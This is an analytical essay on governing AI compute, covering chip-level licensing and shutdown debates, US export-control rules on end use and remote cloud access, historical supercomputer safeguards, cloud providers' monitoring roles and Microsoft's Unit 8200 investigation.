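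The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The March version of the Act addresses whether a chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination, so it would help detect chips in unauthorised locations but not military use.

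### Tampering and older chips

A chip that enforces rules has to withstand tampering by its owner, who may have it in a laboratory for months. According to the RAND report, the H100's existing security features don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack, because Nvidia designed them for customers who share a cloud.

Ansari replies that the protection needed depends on the attacker. To deter a company from avoiding licence fees, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The review therefore recommends trying to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as the IAEA does with its seals. It describes a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger, because every chip in a production run would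 have it.

The expense of unlocking chips is an obstacle to large training runs but not to small ones. Fine-tuning on military text takes about 29 chip-hours, so an army with one unlocked chip could do it in little more than a day, if the chip had enough memory. A thief who obtained the licensing authority's secret key could issue licences for every chip without opening any of them.

Millions of AI chips already in use have none of these features. Their share of the world's computing power will shrink as companies install new chips. If the total doubled every year, today's chips would make up a sixteenth of it after four years. This decline would help enforce a cap on the largest training runs, which need many of the newest chips, but old chips could still run a targeting model. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could probably govern only the most computation-intensive AI, and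 that determined groups will always find some chips outside it.

### Who controls the off-switch

If one government can refuse to renew the licence a chip needs to run, it has power over every importer. In a trade dispute, it could shut down the chips in another country's hospitals and banks as well as those in its military laboratories. Ansari calls the main objection to remote shutdown political and points out that the IAEA, the usual model for such schemes, cannot switch off a country's reactors.

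On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

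Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors through which anyone could remotely access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit a flaw built permanently into the hardware. He contrasted kill switches with software that finds or wipes a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use. Fleet Intelligence is also software, but neoclouds outside the United States have no longer been free to refuse it since the announcement of November 2026.

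Petrie and colleagues respond to the fear of foreign control. They argue that guarantee processors that only verify would give no state a new means of coercion. If the processors also enforced rules, each change could require the approval of several major states. Petrie and colleagues would also publish the whole design so that any government could look for hidden functions.

If several governments share control of chip licences, the voting rule determines who can cause or prevent a shutdown. If five governments must all sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If chips keep running until all five vote to stop them, any one government can protect an ally that has broken the rules. A majority vote avoids both outcomes, but three governments could then shut down the chips of the other two. Letting chips with expired licences keep working in small clusters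 could reduce the damage from a shutdown. This would keep a hospital running but also permit small military jobs.

Abuse could also come from a country's own government or its largest companies. A government could deny licences to its critics, and established AI companies could lobby for rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to meet. David Dalrymple, who had the original idea for the guarantee processor, wanted to prevent this by building in permanent limits on future rules, so that the chips would never have to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible in early versions, partly because engineers would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to detect them.

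Chipmakers fear losing customers who don't want chips that a foreign government can restrict. In August 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20. They also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much the backdoor allegation mattered. In a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites, very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up the growth of a rival's chip industry.

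The same features might also open new markets. The RAND report examined them as a way to exempt some chips from export restrictions, and Petrie and colleagues expect that secure hardware would let governments approve sales to countries they now consider too risky. A licensed chip could still attract a buyer who would otherwise get no advanced chips, but a buyer with a good domestic alternative would have less reason to accept the lock. China is trying to develop such an alternative.

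## Export rules based on the user and the stated purpose

Few of the AI chips on sale can enforce a licence by themselves, so governments that control their export rely on what they can learn about the buyer. They restrict some destinations, publish lists of users who need a licence, and ask buyers to declare what the goods are for. The United States has tried for decades to keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons programmes while allowing sales of the same machines for civilian work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the US rules.

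### Military end use, military end users and supercomputers

Catch-all controls cover goods that are not on any control list. According to SIPRI, they generally apply if the goods are destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

The American regulations define "military end use" as building an item into a weapon or other listed military item, or using it to support the operation, maintenance, development or production of one. The word "operation" makes this wider than the EU's definition. An army that plans supply convoys on rented servers, for example, is arguably supporting the operation of its military lorries. The definition would still not cover the park rangers' personnel files.

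A "military end user" is a country's armed forces, national guard, national police or intelligence service, or anyone else whose work is intended to support military end uses. A national police force that uses AI to sort traffic fines is therefore a military end user. A private company is one only if its work has that purpose, so for companies the user test depends on the purpose test. BIS publishes a list of known military end users, but a company that isn't on it may still be one. These controls apply to a small group of countries that includes China.

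The rule on supercomputers avoids intentions altogether. It requires a licence for items that will help to build, run or maintain a supercomputer in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A supercomputer, for this purpose, is a system that can do at least 10¹⁷ operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). An H100 can do at most 6.7 × 10¹³ 64-bit operations per second, so the number of chips that makes a supercomputer is

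10¹⁷ / (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1,500.

About 190 servers can hold 1,500 H100s, and they take up far less than the permitted space. Legally, this is an end use, but an inspector could establish it by counting chips. A weather service and a missile laboratory that each had 1,500 H100s would have the same end use.

### What a seller is taken to know

An exporter needs a licence under these end-use rules only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. Knowledge includes certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

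BIS lets sellers rely on what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag, meaning a fact that doesn't fit the customer's account. One of its standard examples is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. A seller that notices a red flag has to ask questions, and may not tell its sales staff to avoid information from customers.

Suppose a company in Chile orders 1,000 chips and declares that they are for weather forecasting, but they are for a Chinese weapons laboratory. If nothing about the order looks odd, the seller does not know their real purpose and can ship them without breaking the end-use rule. If an engineer notices that the delivery address is a freight agent's warehouse, the seller must find out why. If a manager tells the engineer to forget the address, the seller may be treated as knowing about the laboratory. The chips have the same military purpose in all three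 cases, so whether the seller breaks the rule depends on the seller's conduct. A record of lawful sales is therefore only weak evidence that the buyers are civilian.

The standard does have some force when the buyer's name alone should have warned the seller. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, when it had reason to believe they would be used in nuclear weapons work, and was fined $8.5 million. Prosecutors didn't have to prove what the laboratory had calculated on the computers.

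### A weather computer in New Delhi

In the 1980s, American officials wanted more than a declaration before they allowed the most powerful computers to be exported to some countries. India asked for a Cray X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer, to forecast the monsoon. The United States feared that the machine could also help design nuclear weapons or break codes, so it refused that model but agreed to sell the single-processor X-MP/14 for a weather centre in New Delhi. The sale came with limits on who could use the computer, records of what they ran on it, and site visits.

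American export regulations in the 1990s listed such safeguards for high-performance computers, and officials could choose among them when they approved a licence.

- **Purpose:** The buyer may use the computer only for the approved activities, and the exporter may supply only software that supports them.
- **Users:** Security staff decide who is acceptable as a user, open the accounts and assign the passwords.
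- **Jobs:** Staff may inspect any program before it runs, suspend a run in progress and examine its output.
- **Records:** Staff check the usage logs every day and keep them for at least a year.
- **Supervision:** Somebody watches over the computer's security day and night, and the exporter provides representatives to guide the work.

This closely resembles what researchers now propose for AI data centres, except that people do the checking instead of meters and signed certificates. It is also better than most of those proposals at identifying purpose, because someone who reads a program can tell a monsoon forecast from a bomb simulation even if both calculate how fluids move. Its weakness was that the buyer employed the security staff who read the programs, and the exporter, who guided them, hoped to sell more computers.

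Visits by officials after delivery couldn't make up for this. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reported in 1998 that such visits helped to detect and deter the physical diversion of computers but traditionally did not verify how the computers were used. Some countries didn't allow the visits, and China reportedly agreed to them only in June 1998, with limitations.

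By then the United States had stopped closely supervising many machines. From 1996, an exporter could sell a mid-range high-performance computer to a civilian buyer in China, India or Russia without a licence, but still needed one for a military buyer. The exporter had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. In 1997 American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer, supposedly for a scientific institute near Beijing, was at a military research institute in Changsha. The computer was returned to the United States. Congress responded that year by requiring advance notice of such sales and a visit after each delivery.

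The Sun case is good evidence that visits can expose a false location or user, but no evidence that they can expose a false purpose. If the institute near Beijing had done the military work itself, the computer would have attracted much less attention.

Close supervision would be affordable again at the largest sites, because a team of resident inspectors costs very little next to a data centre estimated at $3.8 billion in the 100 MW example. The variety of work is a harder problem. The centre in New Delhi had one main task and a limited group of users, so an unexpected program would stand out in a daily log. A commercial cloud may run thousands of customers' programs in a day, and few of those customers would let a foreign government's inspectors read them.

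The restrictions also had the drawback of encouraging India to build its own supercomputers. India set up a programme after the dispute over the Cray and had a working machine, the PARAM 8000, by 1991.

### From selling chips to renting them

The supervised exports were of computers delivered to the buyer, but American law long treated rented computing power differently. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent access to the same chip abroad.

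Chinese companies did so on a large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of several American clouds. He also said much of the new data-centre capacity in Malaysia served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Lennart Heim pointed out that that month's AI Diffusion export rule did not deal with remote access. The US government never enforced the rule.

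The rule of 19 November 2026 closes part of this gap by restricting chip exports, but it does not classify rentals as exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case.

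If a data centre takes on such customers after the sale, whoever makes the transfer, such as its owner or operator, needs the licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that a foreign company can't avoid the rule by building the chips into its own product, because the rule applies however small the product's share of American content. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule seems not to cover chips that never leave the United States, since it applies to exports and to transfers abroad.

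The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American company and a Malaysian company with neighbouring data centres in Johor would therefore face different rules even if they used the same chips for the same work.

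The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for artificial intelligence, and it calls Nvidia's ordinary data-centre chips "SI semiconductors". The new term does not limit the rule to AI that outperforms people. According to a footnote, an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence". BIS (2026) still used "artificial intelligence" in January 2026.

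### How much computing power is significant

The threshold for a "significant" volume is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter numbers. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

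1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The new threshold is less than half the limit in the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small shipments, which was 26,900,000 TPP a year for each user, or about 1,700 H100s. A customs notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described quantities within that limit as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". Satellites wouldn't help to find a breach of the new threshold, because 760 H100s and their servers draw just under 1 MW, a tenth of the minimum they can reliably detect.

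However, TPP measures speed, and the harm the rule is meant to prevent depends more on the total amount of computation. The table applies the threshold to four ways a Chinese company could rent H100s. It assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed and that the length of the lease does not affect how the threshold applies.

| Chips rented | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? | Work done |
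|---|---|---|---|
| 800 at one data centre, for an hour | 12.7 million | Yes | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 700 at one data centre, for a year | 11.1 million | No | 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 500 at each of two separate data centres, for a year | 7.9 million at each | No | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total |
| 500 at each of two linked data centres, for a year | 15.8 million | Yes | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total |

Linked data centres count as one. Morrison Foerster describes them as networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. That covers the obvious way to divide a big training run. But a customer could also rent from two unrelated companies, so that neither sees a total above the threshold, and might link the two halves of the run itself, using training methods that synchronise only every half hour or so.

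Like a limit on cluster size, the threshold works better for large models than for small military jobs. The earlier example of fine-tuning on military text would take two and a half minutes on 700 H100s, which fall below the threshold.

### Finding out who the customer is

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes looking for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. Suppose a start-up in Penang rents 1,000 chips from a data centre. A holding company in Singapore owns the start-up, and a technology group in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The data centre needs a licence because the start-up's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

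If the Shenzhen group owns only 40 per cent, the check should still find the connection, but the group may not count as the parent. The data centre then has to work out who controls the start-up. If the start-up has no Chinese owner but rents its 1,000 chips onward to the Shenzhen group, the licence requirement applies again, because the rule covers indirect access. The data centre will learn of this only if it knows who the start-up's customers are.

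The new rule follows the same reasoning as earlier rules about chip ownership. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips were going. Morrison Foerster calls some of the November rule's claims about the legality of older rental arrangements "contestable". Data centres that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 advice can at least cite a published position.

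### How anyone would verify a recommender

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is the only part of the November rule that depends on what the chips compute. A recommender scores each item in a catalogue for a particular user and shows the items with the highest scores. BIS names online shops and social media companies as typical users of these systems, and says that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as other AI.

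The reason is plausible for a shop but less convincing for a social network. A social network's recommender decides which posts millions of people see, and BIS includes "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule. The rule also relies heavily on the word "commercial", because an intelligence agency could use much the same program to rank intercepted messages by relevance to each analyst.

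A data centre that wants to rely on the exemption could start with the customer's written declaration, then check whether the customer's business needs a recommender. This check would expose a shell company with no shop or app, but it would help little with ByteDance, which runs some of the world's most heavily used recommenders and also develops large language models. ByteDance's declaration would fit its business whether it was running a recommender or a language model.

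Physical traces might help distinguish some recommenders from language model training. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables of users and products, whereas training a language model involves far more multiplication. But the designs are converging, and in 2024 researchers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that was built much like a language model. A classifier trained on older recommenders could easily misclassify it as forbidden training, and a customer could use the resemblance to pass off forbidden training as a recommender.

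Even a reliable test would have to run all the time. Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 5,000 H100s and declares that they run its recommender. They do so for 16 hours a day, but for the 8 hours when most shoppers are asleep they train a language model. In 90 nights they would perform

5,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 28,800 × 90 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is more than twice what 760 chips, the threshold number, could do by training nonstop for the same 90 days. An inspector who came in the afternoon would find a genuine recommender system. Compute accounting could reveal the extra work if the auditor knew how many recommendations the company had served and how much computation each one took. The computation per recommendation depends on the model's design, which the company would want to keep secret.

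The exemption is therefore hardest to check for the companies most likely to use it. Removing it would make the rule easier to enforce, because the data centre would need to know only the customer's identity and the number of chips. But it would also extend licence requirements to much of the computing used for online shopping.

### When identity stands in for purpose

BIS justifies the November rule by its concern about models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities". This resembles the effect test, but the licence requirement depends on where the user is headquartered. A provider needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese hospital group that trains a model on tumour scans. The same requirement does not cover a weapons laboratory in a country outside the listed group, although other controls may apply.

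Using the location of a company's headquarters as a proxy for military use is understandable, because a provider can check the location in an afternoon but has no way to check the company's intentions. The proxy is also better than a random guess, because Chinese law and policy give the state strong means of calling on private companies for military work. How well it separates civilian from military use depends on how many companies do both kinds of work.

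Chinese military purchases suggest that the civilian and military sectors overlap widely. Researchers at CSET identified 273 suppliers in public records of AI equipment that the Chinese armed forces bought in 2020. Most were private technology companies, and only 8 per cent appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists. A screen based on those lists would have let the rest through. The records are old and cover only part of what the armed forces buy, so the true share today may be different.

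Lists can also fail to stop a final user who is on them. In January 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had obtained small batches of restricted Nvidia chips, citing Chinese tender documents. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a university under American export restrictions, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. Neither Nvidia nor its approved retailers were among the suppliers. Nvidia said it complied with export law, required its customers to do the same, and would act if it learned of an unlawful resale.

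Governments and the largest companies disagree about whether those companies count as military. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, to its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent called this a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a supplier to the military. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, of helping the Chinese military against American targets. Alibaba called the claims completely false. The public can't judge the accusation without the intelligence behind it. Even if it is true, most of Alibaba's computing serves shoppers and business customers, so a "military" label that fit the company would still be wrong for most of the computing jobs it runs.

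The Pentagon's list mainly affects the Pentagon's own contracts and purchases, so a company it labels as military can still receive chips if BIS grants a licence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended BIS's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips for China and Macau. Since January, BIS has reviewed applications case by case for some commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000, a limit that an H100 meets.

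Case-by-case review at least lets officials distinguish the hospital group from a missile designer, which they can't do with a headquarters test. But they have to rely largely on the applicant's account of what it will do, so they still face the difficulty of verifying purpose.

A stricter identity test would look at a user's connections. In early 2025 BIS required data-centre operators seeking advance approval to have no ties to any military end user, and applied the same requirement to their parents, subsidiaries and staff in their professional roles. Another exception uses the category "private sector end user", which includes individuals only if they are not acting for a foreign government. Tests like these catch more intermediaries, but they would also exclude many companies whose only tie is one contract or one shared laboratory, and individuals secretly acting for a government will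 not disclose it on the form.

### Better checks before the sale

Avellar's paper proposes ways to improve these checks within about a year. Exporters would verify the end user with specialised software that searches company filings and other public records for links to restricted organisations. This is a stronger version of the "know your customer" checks that banks make. Someone looking up the Penang start-up might stop at the holding company in Singapore, but software that compares directors, addresses and shareholders across several countries has a better chance of finding the link to Shenzhen.

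The exporter would verify the end use by comparing the buyer's declaration with public evidence of its business. The bakery with the sophisticated computers would fail this check, as would a supposed weather company that had never published a forecast or hired a meteorologist. Avellar suggested that cloud providers could make similar checks if the export regulations came to cover cloud access. The regulations have partly covered it since November.

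The method tests whether a declaration is believable, which is easier to establish than whether it is true. A real retailer could believably declare that it needs 1,000 chips to forecast stock, then lend half of them to an army. Companies that serve both civilian and military customers pass most easily, because they have real civilian work to cite. The checks should therefore work best against front companies, and should also make them more expensive to set up, since a convincing front would need staff, customers and a history. By Avellar's standard, a mechanism is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined buyer can still get past it.

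Another limit, according to Avellar, is that the search for hidden owners is a screen before export and can't serve as continuous monitoring. A company that is independent in March may have a new owner in June. The November rule legally covers such changes, but the chip's manufacturer wouldn't necessarily hear about them.

BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar expects that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall. The paper therefore relies on exporters to do the checking, or on independent auditors whom BIS would accredit. Exporters can start at once, but they lose a sale whenever they find a problem. Auditors would have less reason to ignore problems, provided that exporters could not choose the most lenient one, but no accreditation system exists yet.

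Avellar wants an investigation when a check turns up something suspicious, but public records will seldom be enough for that. SIPRI notes that transfers of software and technical data are much less visible to export authorities than shipments of goods, so proving a violation can take specialised audits with digital forensics. For rented chips, the company that runs the data centre holds most of the records an investigator would want, such as accounts, payments and the times jobs ran.

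## What cloud providers can know about their customers' work

A company that rents out AI chips can learn more about their use than an exporter or a satellite analyst can, because the work runs on its own machines. How much it learns depends on which records it keeps and which of them it is allowed to read.

| Level | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
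| Account data | Name, payment, chips rented, hours | Yes, because it has to send a bill | Who rented the chips, and the most computation they could have done |
| Technical data | Power draw, network traffic, how busy the chips are | It can collect this, but may not keep it for long | The kind of computation, and roughly how much |
| Content | Code, training data, prompts, stored files | Often on its machines, but contracts or encryption usually stop staff from reading it | What the work is about, which is evidence of its purpose |

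Account data is more useful than it looks. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips can do at most

2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5,184,000 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

at their peak 16-bit speed. The provider can tell from the bill alone that nobody used those chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the American order of 2023 required a report. But the name on the bill may belong to a front company.

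Technical data shows what kind of work the chips were doing. The provider can read the chips' counters without the customer's help. Classifiers recognise undisguised training well, but they can't distinguish a hospital's work from an air force's.

Only the content of a customer's work bears directly on its purpose. Customers usually encrypt this content in storage and on the network, sometimes with keys that the provider doesn't hold. The chip normally has to work on decrypted data, so a provider could in principle copy it from the machine's memory, but confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Unlike a company that rents out bare chips, one that sells access to a finished model receives prompts in readable form and could check them automatically if its contracts allowed.

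### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed giving cloud providers a legal role in AI regulation, similar to that of airlines and banks in other fields. An airline has to check who its passengers are, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. A cloud provider would have roughly similar duties for large training runs.

1. As a record keeper, the provider checks the customer's identity and stores high-level information about its use of the chips.
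2. As a verifier, it uses technical data to judge whether the customer is training a model and how much computation has gone into it. It compares the result with what the customer has reported to the regulator.
3. As an enforcer, it reports a violation, and may restrict the customer's access to the chips.

The proposal would also make providers responsible for protecting customers' models from theft. It is attractive partly because a few large providers serve most of the companies that matter, so a regulator would deal with fewer firms than a bank regulator does. It is also more precise than an export ban, because a provider can suspend a single account, while a ban stops chips from reaching hospitals as well as the army.

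Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot check which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to the code and data. The scheme can help enforce a reporting threshold or a licence, but it was not designed to find military work. It is also harder to apply to companies that develop AI in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would count this internal use as if an outside customer had bought it, but the company would still be reporting on itself.

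The United States had already started on the first step. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed, based on a 2021 executive order, that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal would also have required them to report when foreign customers trained highly capable models, a requirement added by the October 2023 executive order. According to *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use of U.S. Cloud*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services and would have let the government restrict malicious users' access.

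Among the industry's objections, the trade group i2Coalition asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That is reasonable if providers can't look inside the models, but it would also have turned the report into a declaration by the customer, which a dishonest customer could falsify.

President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The 2021 order survived that repeal, but the department seems never to have issued a final rule on customer identification. Heim and colleagues' proposal to extend the checks to American customers training at the largest scale wasn't adopted either. The November 2026 export rule on remote access restored part of the record-keeping role by requiring data centres to investigate who owns their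 customers. The verifier's role, for which Rahman and Tajdari developed their classifier, remains mostly a research topic. Providers do act as enforcers, but of their own terms of service.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the best-known case of a provider enforcing its terms against an army, the customer never hid its identity. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, Sariel wanted to move vast amounts of top-secret intelligence into Azure and won Nadella's support for a plan to give the unit a customised, segregated area there.

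By the spring of 2025, employees and journalists were asking whether the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence of this, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied, but it did not list its own cloud, Azure, among these limits.

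On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response* records that Microsoft told the Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit had planned to store. This statement and the Guardian's account of the Seattle meeting could both be true, because a company can agree to host secret files without asking what is in them.

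Microsoft's standard terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August it announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. Brad Smith, the company's president, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report. This evidence included information on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

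This was largely account data and office correspondence. Microsoft presumably had much of it before August, but a large storage bill is about as consistent with ordinary backups as with an archive of phone calls. The journalists' sources knew what the files were, and the bills could corroborate their account once they had given it. Smith acknowledged that some of those sources were outside the company and "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

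On 25 September 2025 (some later accounts say October), Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. It kept the ministry as a customer for other software and cloud services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services properly. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, the calls continued to be stored, though no longer by Microsoft.

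The consequences inside the company came later. Microsoft Israel's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left along with other senior staff, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French branch, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* by IHRB, a British institute that studies business and human rights. On 7 May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings.

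Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026 and said the factual findings hadn't changed. It promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews of its policies, clearer guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. It is also reviewing how it handles security clearances outside the United States. Microsoft doesn't say what went wrong with clearances, but one possible problem is that an employee with a foreign clearance knows what a project is for and may not tell headquarters.

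The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* objects that nobody examined the contents of the military data and that the summary left out the staff departures. The first objection is fair on the available evidence, since the public still knows only that the records supported "elements" of the reporting. But Microsoft could not have examined the contents without breaking its privacy promise to every customer.

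In December, two campaign groups, Eko and The Rights Forum, filed a new complaint asking the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care and other purposes. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* (2026) reports that the groups rely on records from a whistleblower inside Microsoft, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed. The groups say technical logs show that servers in Middenmeer, in the Netherlands, handle monitoring, security and login functions for the app. If they are right, ordinary technical logs can sometimes identify a particular application, which reveals much more about the purpose of the computing than a power reading does. Microsoft said it would look into the claims but that, for data-protection reasons,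 it does not monitor customers' activity, according to *Sızdırılan belgeler Microsoft'un İsrail'in gözetleme altyapısındaki rolünü ortaya çıkardı* (2026), an article on the Turkish news site Yakın Doğu Haber that relays a Politico report.

In the Unit 8200 case, Microsoft knew from the start that the use was military, because the account name showed it. Its terms allowed military customers but prohibited a particular purpose, and the company took years to establish that the use was unauthorised. The scheme proposed by Heim and colleagues would probably not have helped, because storing phone calls involves no training and too little arithmetic to come near a threshold for large AI models.

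### Resellers and customers with several providers

Microsoft at least knew who its customer was. When a chip owner sells computing power through a reseller, the owner has the technical data and the reseller has the customer's name. Neither can connect a suspicious job with the organisation behind it unless they share records. The owner could require resellers to pass on their customers' names, but a reseller may fear that its supplier will use the names to take its customers. Requiring names only when an investigator asks would ease that fear, but the investigator would then depend on every reseller in the chain having kept honest records.

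A customer can also divide its work among several providers. If a developer splits a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among three, each provider handles 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, so none has anything to report. Rahman and Tajdari call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports. They cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect it, provided that each provider can recognise training on its own machines, because a regulator could then add up the parts.

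With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, all three providers would have to report the run. To stay under it, the developer would have to split the run among at least 25 providers. The parts would have to keep exchanging updates, so each provider might notice regular traffic to the same outside addresses. The lower threshold would also cover more customers who have nothing to hide. The regulator can add up the parts only if it can tell that they belong together, which is difficult if the developer uses a different company name with each provider.

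An army fine-tuning one model on military text would not need a reseller or a second provider to avoid notice, because 29 chip-hours would not stand out on a single bill.

### Objections to closer monitoring

Even records without content can be sensitive. A competitor could use them to learn when a company started training its next model, and a government could use them to watch its critics. Heim and colleagues accept that regulators must weigh the benefits of reporting duties against the risks of misuse and government overreach. They would therefore apply the duties only to the few companies that use enough computing power to build the most advanced models. They point out that data protection law mainly protects people and places fewer limits on data about companies. In many cases, a provider could keep the records to itself until an authority had legal grounds to ask for them.

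This answers the objection for large training runs but not for small military jobs, which a provider could find only by examining the content of many civilian customers' work.

Laws in several countries set a precedent for examining some content by requiring providers to deal with child sexual abuse material. A program can look for it by comparing files with a list of hashes of known images, so staff don't have to read everybody's files. No comparable list exists for military uses, and an army's stock forecast would not match one if it did. Heim and colleagues hope that, with more research, confidential computing will make it unnecessary for providers to read content, but a customer would have to agree to use it.

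Smith bases both principles behind Microsoft's investigation on privacy: the company does not help with mass surveillance, and it does not read its customers' files. These principles conflicted here, because the promise not to read the Israeli military's files made it harder to discover that the military was storing the private calls of Palestinians, who had no contract with Microsoft and no say in its terms. Anyone who defends customer confidentiality on grounds of privacy has to consider the Palestinians' privacy too. That doesn't justify reading every customer's files, but it strengthens the case for investigating when an outsider brings credible evidence and for protecting employees who report concerns.

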